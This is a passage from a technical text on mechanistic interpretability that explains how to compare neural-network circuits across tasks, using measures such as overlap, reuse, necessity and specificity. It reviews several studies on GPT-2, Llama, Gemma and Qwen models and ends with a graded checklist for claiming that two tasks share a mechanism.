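Two circuits can even consist of exactly the same parts and still work differently. Imagine that both tasks depend on heads P, Q and R and on feature $j$, with these connections:

| Connection | Copying | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| P to $j$ | Yes | No |
| Q to $j$ | No | Yes |
| P to R | No | Yes |
| Q to R | Yes | No |
| $j$ to R | Yes | Yes |

The IoU of the parts is 1, but the IoU of the connections is 1/5 because the tasks share only the connection from $j$ to R. Most published comparisons of circuits count parts, so they would not show this difference.

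### General-purpose parts and the third task

A part can also have the same role in two tasks because it has that role in almost every task. Here are invented results for two parts, in points of accuracy lost after ablation:

| Part ablated | Copying | Translation | Judging whether a review is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Y | 20 | 18 | 1 |

An analyst who tested only copying and translation would draw the same conclusion about X and Y. The unrelated task shows that X is a general-purpose part, while Y does something needed for copying and translation but not for judging reviews. Subtracting the harm to the unrelated task from the average harm to the other two gives a specificity of 0 points for X and 18 for Y.

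Copying and translation do share X, even though X has low specificity. But sharing X links translation to copying no more closely than to judging reviews. A researcher who studied copying to learn about translation would mostly learn about something the model does everywhere. The dense features described earlier are obvious candidates for parts like X.

The reviews in the unrelated task differ from the copying prompts in layout, length and kind of answer, and Y might respond to any of these. The analyst should therefore add another unrelated task that matches the original two tasks in all three respects. The model must also perform each unrelated task well above chance, or ablation will have little room to lower accuracy.

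### Overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) compared how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. In one prompt, three people were born in February, March and April, and the model has to predict the fourth person's birth month. To find each circuit, they removed heads and MLP blocks one at a time and kept those whose removal lowered performance below 80 percent of normal.

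Four heads were important in all three circuits. The table shows how much performance fell when the researchers removed each one from a task's circuit:

| Head | Apparent job | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Recognises repeated tokens | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | Detects neighbouring members of a sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Passes them to the last position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
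| 9.1 | Attends to the latest member and promotes the next | 35% | 28% | 43% |

The MLP in layer 9 mattered even more, with a drop of over 90 percent. Lan and colleagues conclude that the tasks share a sub-circuit whose parts perform the same function in each task.

They also tried the circuit earlier research had found for the names task, in which the model chooses between two people. With only that circuit working normally, the model preferred the latest member of the sequence to the next one, so it failed on all three sequence tasks. This shows that not every circuit can continue a sequence. However, the names circuit includes head 0.1 and every MLP, so two of the five important shared parts also belong to an unrelated task. The paper says that head 0.1 does not seem specific to sequences. Heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 are not in the names circuit, which makes them better candidates for a mechanism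 shared by the sequence tasks.

The evidence from a larger model, Llama 2 7B, is harder to interpret. Ablating the 80 to 90 heads in any of the three sequence circuits made the model fail on at least 98 percent of two-digit additions and 92 percent of two-digit subtractions. Ablating 100 random heads made it fail on 33 percent of the additions and 20 percent of the subtractions. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. But the result would be the same if the model needed the ablated heads for nearly everything, and a test on an unrelated task, such as naming capitals, would have helped to check this, since all of these tests involved numbers or ordered sequences.

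In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small model to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They then tested whether the circuit for one operation could perform another, rather than only counting the parts the circuits shared. During the test, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value.

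The circuits for repeating a string, swapping its ends and echoing its last symbol could all copy. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others. This fits the idea that the other operations use copying.

But overlap didn't reliably predict what a circuit could do. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had some of the highest overlaps (IoU of 0.36 to 0.42), but they did worse than other circuits on tasks they weren't found for. The swap circuit reversed 27 percent of strings correctly, compared with 96 percent for the reverse circuit.

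A circuit's score on a second task can exaggerate transfer, because the score is informative only where the two tasks require different answers. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swapping, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the full model. But copying and swapping give the same output except at the two ends of the string, and on the symbols that differ, the circuit scored 0.01.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could echo the last symbol, but together they did so correctly 78 percent of the time. This suggests some modularity, although the average values outside a circuit may also influence which operation the model performs. The researchers point out that what a circuit leaves out helps determine its behaviour. Their ten tasks all edit strings, so the study can't distinguish parts that edit strings from parts the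 model needs for any output.

### Measuring specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) object that such studies treat shared parts as a sign of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs them. The objection seems right, except that it is a little unfair to Merullo and colleagues, who compared their two main tasks with two less similar ones.

To test it, they studied six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with two to four billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating expressions like "true and (false or true)", the names task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in the prompt, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

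For each of 1,000 prompts per task, an attribution method estimated how much every part mattered, and the top 10 percent became that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every part that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

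If a prompt's circuit has 70 parts and 63 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 0.9. High reuse means the model relies on mostly the same parts from one prompt to the next.

The next measure, necessity, compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set $R$ of equal size and similar composition. If $\text{acc}(S)$ is the accuracy after ablating $S$, and $\text{acc}(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy without ablation, then

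$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task A loses when the experimenter ablates task B's circuit. With $T$ tasks, the specificity gap for task A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating Addition's own circuit lowers the Addition score by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points.

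Li and Subramani used two attribution methods. EAP-IG is a variant of the integrated-gradients method described earlier. RelP needs only one backward pass but calculates it by modified rules, which include treating attention patterns as fixed. These were the results:

| Parts and attribution method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
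| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific, except on the names task, where ablating the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zero.

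The gap of 0.7 points partly reflects how much of the model these circuits contain. In Gemma 2 2B, the Addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. A model without nearly all its MLP blocks is unlikely to perform any task, so the lack of specificity is unsurprising and is weak evidence about how the model adds. A circuit this large also leaves only two MLP blocks for a random control. Circuits half the size gave mostly similar results. But with only 1 percent of the parts, the Addition circuit was specific in most models.

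The RelP result for heads and MLP blocks has a different weakness. These circuits had a necessity of 0.11, so ablating them did only slightly more harm than ablating random parts, which leaves little room for a large gap. The average also combines gaps of about 13 points in both Gemma models with gaps close to zero in the other three models.

Li and Subramani then split each pair of circuits into the parts that both tasks used and the parts that only one used. For this test, they kept only heads and MLP blocks that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on every task except Addition. For the other five tasks, ablating the parts exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Ablating the parts exclusive to Addition removed 95 percent of accuracy on Addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. Heads and MLP blocks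 can therefore be fairly specific to one task, though they usually aren't.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 parts: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head put 76 percent of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another put 74 percent on the body of the prompt, much of it on the tokens that mattered for the task, such as the digits in Addition and the names in the names task. The third split its attention between the two. These heads look general-purpose, but the only evidence is where they attend on 16 prompts per task. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do.

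### Circuits made of features

The researchers also repeated the experiment with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, using 16,000 features at each of the 26 layers. These circuits behaved much like neuron circuits, with an average specificity gap of 28.3 percent of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7 percent for neurons and roughly zero for heads and MLP blocks. Reuse averaged 17.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons and over 90 percent on every task for heads and MLP blocks.

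Although the feature circuits are task-specific, they are not entirely separate. On Addition, the colour questions and the ARC questions, ablating another task's feature circuit still lowered accuracy by 26 to 31 percent of its original value. The tests also left in place the reconstruction error, which contained 53 percent of the variance at one late layer. This error may have retained some general-purpose information, which would make the features look more specific than the computation is.

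The names task shows that co-activation can be a poor guide to causal role. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that were in the circuit on at least half of the prompts, and the model still answered every prompt correctly. When they instead ablated the top 10 percent of features for each prompt, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the layout of the sentence, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

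This comparison isn't quite fair, because the individual sets contained at least four times as many features. But the conclusion fits the earlier finding that some GPT-2 features support only one name. If the conclusion is right, choosing features that are active on most prompts of both tasks may select those that respond to the prompts' layout and miss those that produce the answer.

### Reuse and generalisation

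Low specificity isn't necessarily a fault in a circuit. Li and Subramani acknowledge that models may develop operations they can apply to many tasks, and may generalise this way. A model that can retrieve any item from its context doesn't need a separate mechanism for each kind of item. On this view, general-purpose parts are important to study, and finding them in both copying and translation is a discovery about both tasks.

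Arithmetic provides some evidence for this view. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4 percent of the problems in numerals, but 36.4 percent in English words, 17.9 percent in Spanish and 6.8 percent in Italian.

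To find the units involved, the researchers compared each problem with a version that had plus and minus swapped. They estimated how much each MLP unit contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem, and took the top 1 percent as the circuit. The circuit for numerals had an average IoU of 0.145 with the English circuit, 0.078 with the Spanish one and 0.069 with the Italian one. The three languages ranked in the same order by accuracy. Models with more overlap between numerals and English tended to be better at the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75.

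The pattern held for individual problems too. When a problem written in words hardly engaged the numeral circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee one. As a check, de Varda and colleagues patched the circuit's activations from a problem written in words into a version, also in words, with the signs changed. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the patch restored more of the original preference on problems the model could solve than on problems it could not. The relationship was much weaker for random units.

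These results support the idea that models generalise by reusing parts, but the paper states that its method can measure only whether two formats engage the same units, not what those units compute. The four formats are also all arithmetic. In Li and Subramani's experiments, neuron circuits for quite different tasks sometimes had an IoU as high as 0.19, so 0.145 isn't obviously a sign of shared arithmetic, although the two studies built their circuits differently. Measuring how much the numeral circuit overlaps with the circuit for a task outside arithmetic would give a better comparison.

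### How the verdict depends on the method

Whether two tasks appear to share a mechanism can depend on the unit of comparison, and large units tend to exaggerate sharing. For example, each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If copying used 50 of them and translation used a different 50, a comparison of blocks would still count the block as shared.

Analyzing small units can hide a shared mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, each entry in the addition table described earlier would appear in few prompt circuits, even if the model looked up every entry in the same way. Low reuse of neurons or features therefore doesn't show that the model solves each prompt by a different method. An analyst can guard against both errors by comparing circuits at several levels, and by grouping features that do the same job and testing each group as a whole.

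The attribution method also affects which circuit is found, sometimes more than the task does. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. An analyst who used a different method for each task could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms. She should use the same method for both tasks, then repeat the comparison with another. Since RelP treats attention patterns as fixed, it can miss features that work by changing where a head attends.

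A researcher who has found a circuit for copying can compare it with translation in two ways, which support different claims. She can find a new circuit for translation and measure its overlap with the copying circuit, which shows whether the method selects similar parts for both tasks. Or she can ablate the exact parts of the copying circuit during translation, which shows whether translation depends on them. Li and colleagues make this distinction in their study of how models weigh evidence, where they selected attention heads using strings of Bs and Cs.

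They also found that a circuit can depend on details within one task. When they selected eight heads using one order of the letters and patched the same heads with another order, the score for reproducing the effect of the letter counts ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the result without a patch. A copying circuit found with one prompt layout could likewise fail on another, and comparing copying with translation would then mix differences in layout with differences between tasks.

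### Naming the stretch of computation

"Shared mechanism" is often too vague to test because two tasks can share one step and differ in the next. In the sequence study, head 9.1 attends to the latest member of the sequence in all three tasks. When that member is a numeral or a number word, the tokens the head promotes most strongly usually include the next number. When it is "August", they include "eighth" and "ninth" but not "September", so some other part of the model has to supply the name of the next month.

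We can reasonably say that numerals and months share the steps from detecting the sequence to attending to its latest member, but this evidence doesn't show that they share every step from the prompt to the answer.

A useful claim about a shared mechanism specifies the layers and token positions where the shared computation begins and ends, and the units compared. De Varda and colleagues, for instance, scored only MLP units at the last position of the prompt. The overlap they measured therefore doesn't cover earlier positions, where a model may have to turn "forty-four" into a number.

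### From "fires in both" to "same mechanism"

The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each requires the evidence for the ones before it. An analyst who claims at any level that a link is specific to copying and translation must also test unrelated tasks.

1. The feature fires in both tasks. The analyst records its activations on both sets of prompts, states her cutoff and choice of tokens, and compares the overlap with a baseline that allows for how often features fire.
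2. The model uses the feature in both tasks. She ablates it during ordinary runs of each task, compares the harm with that from similarly active features, and checks whether other parts compensate.
3. The feature has the same effect in both tasks. She describes its effect using prompts from one task and shows that the description predicts the effect on new prompts from the other, at strengths the feature normally reaches.
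4. The feature carries the same information in both tasks. She patches its activation, or that of a group of features, from each task into the other. She predicts the answers beforehand and chooses prompts on which a shared readout would give a different result.
5. The same parts feed the feature and read it in both tasks. She uses path patching to measure the connections into and out of the feature in each task, and reports how much of the task's performance depends on them.
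6. The tasks share a mechanism over a stated stretch. She shows that the important parts of that stretch do the same work and have the same connections in both tasks, and that together they account for most of what the model does there. The result should hold for new prompt layouts, more than one attribution method and more than one size of unit.
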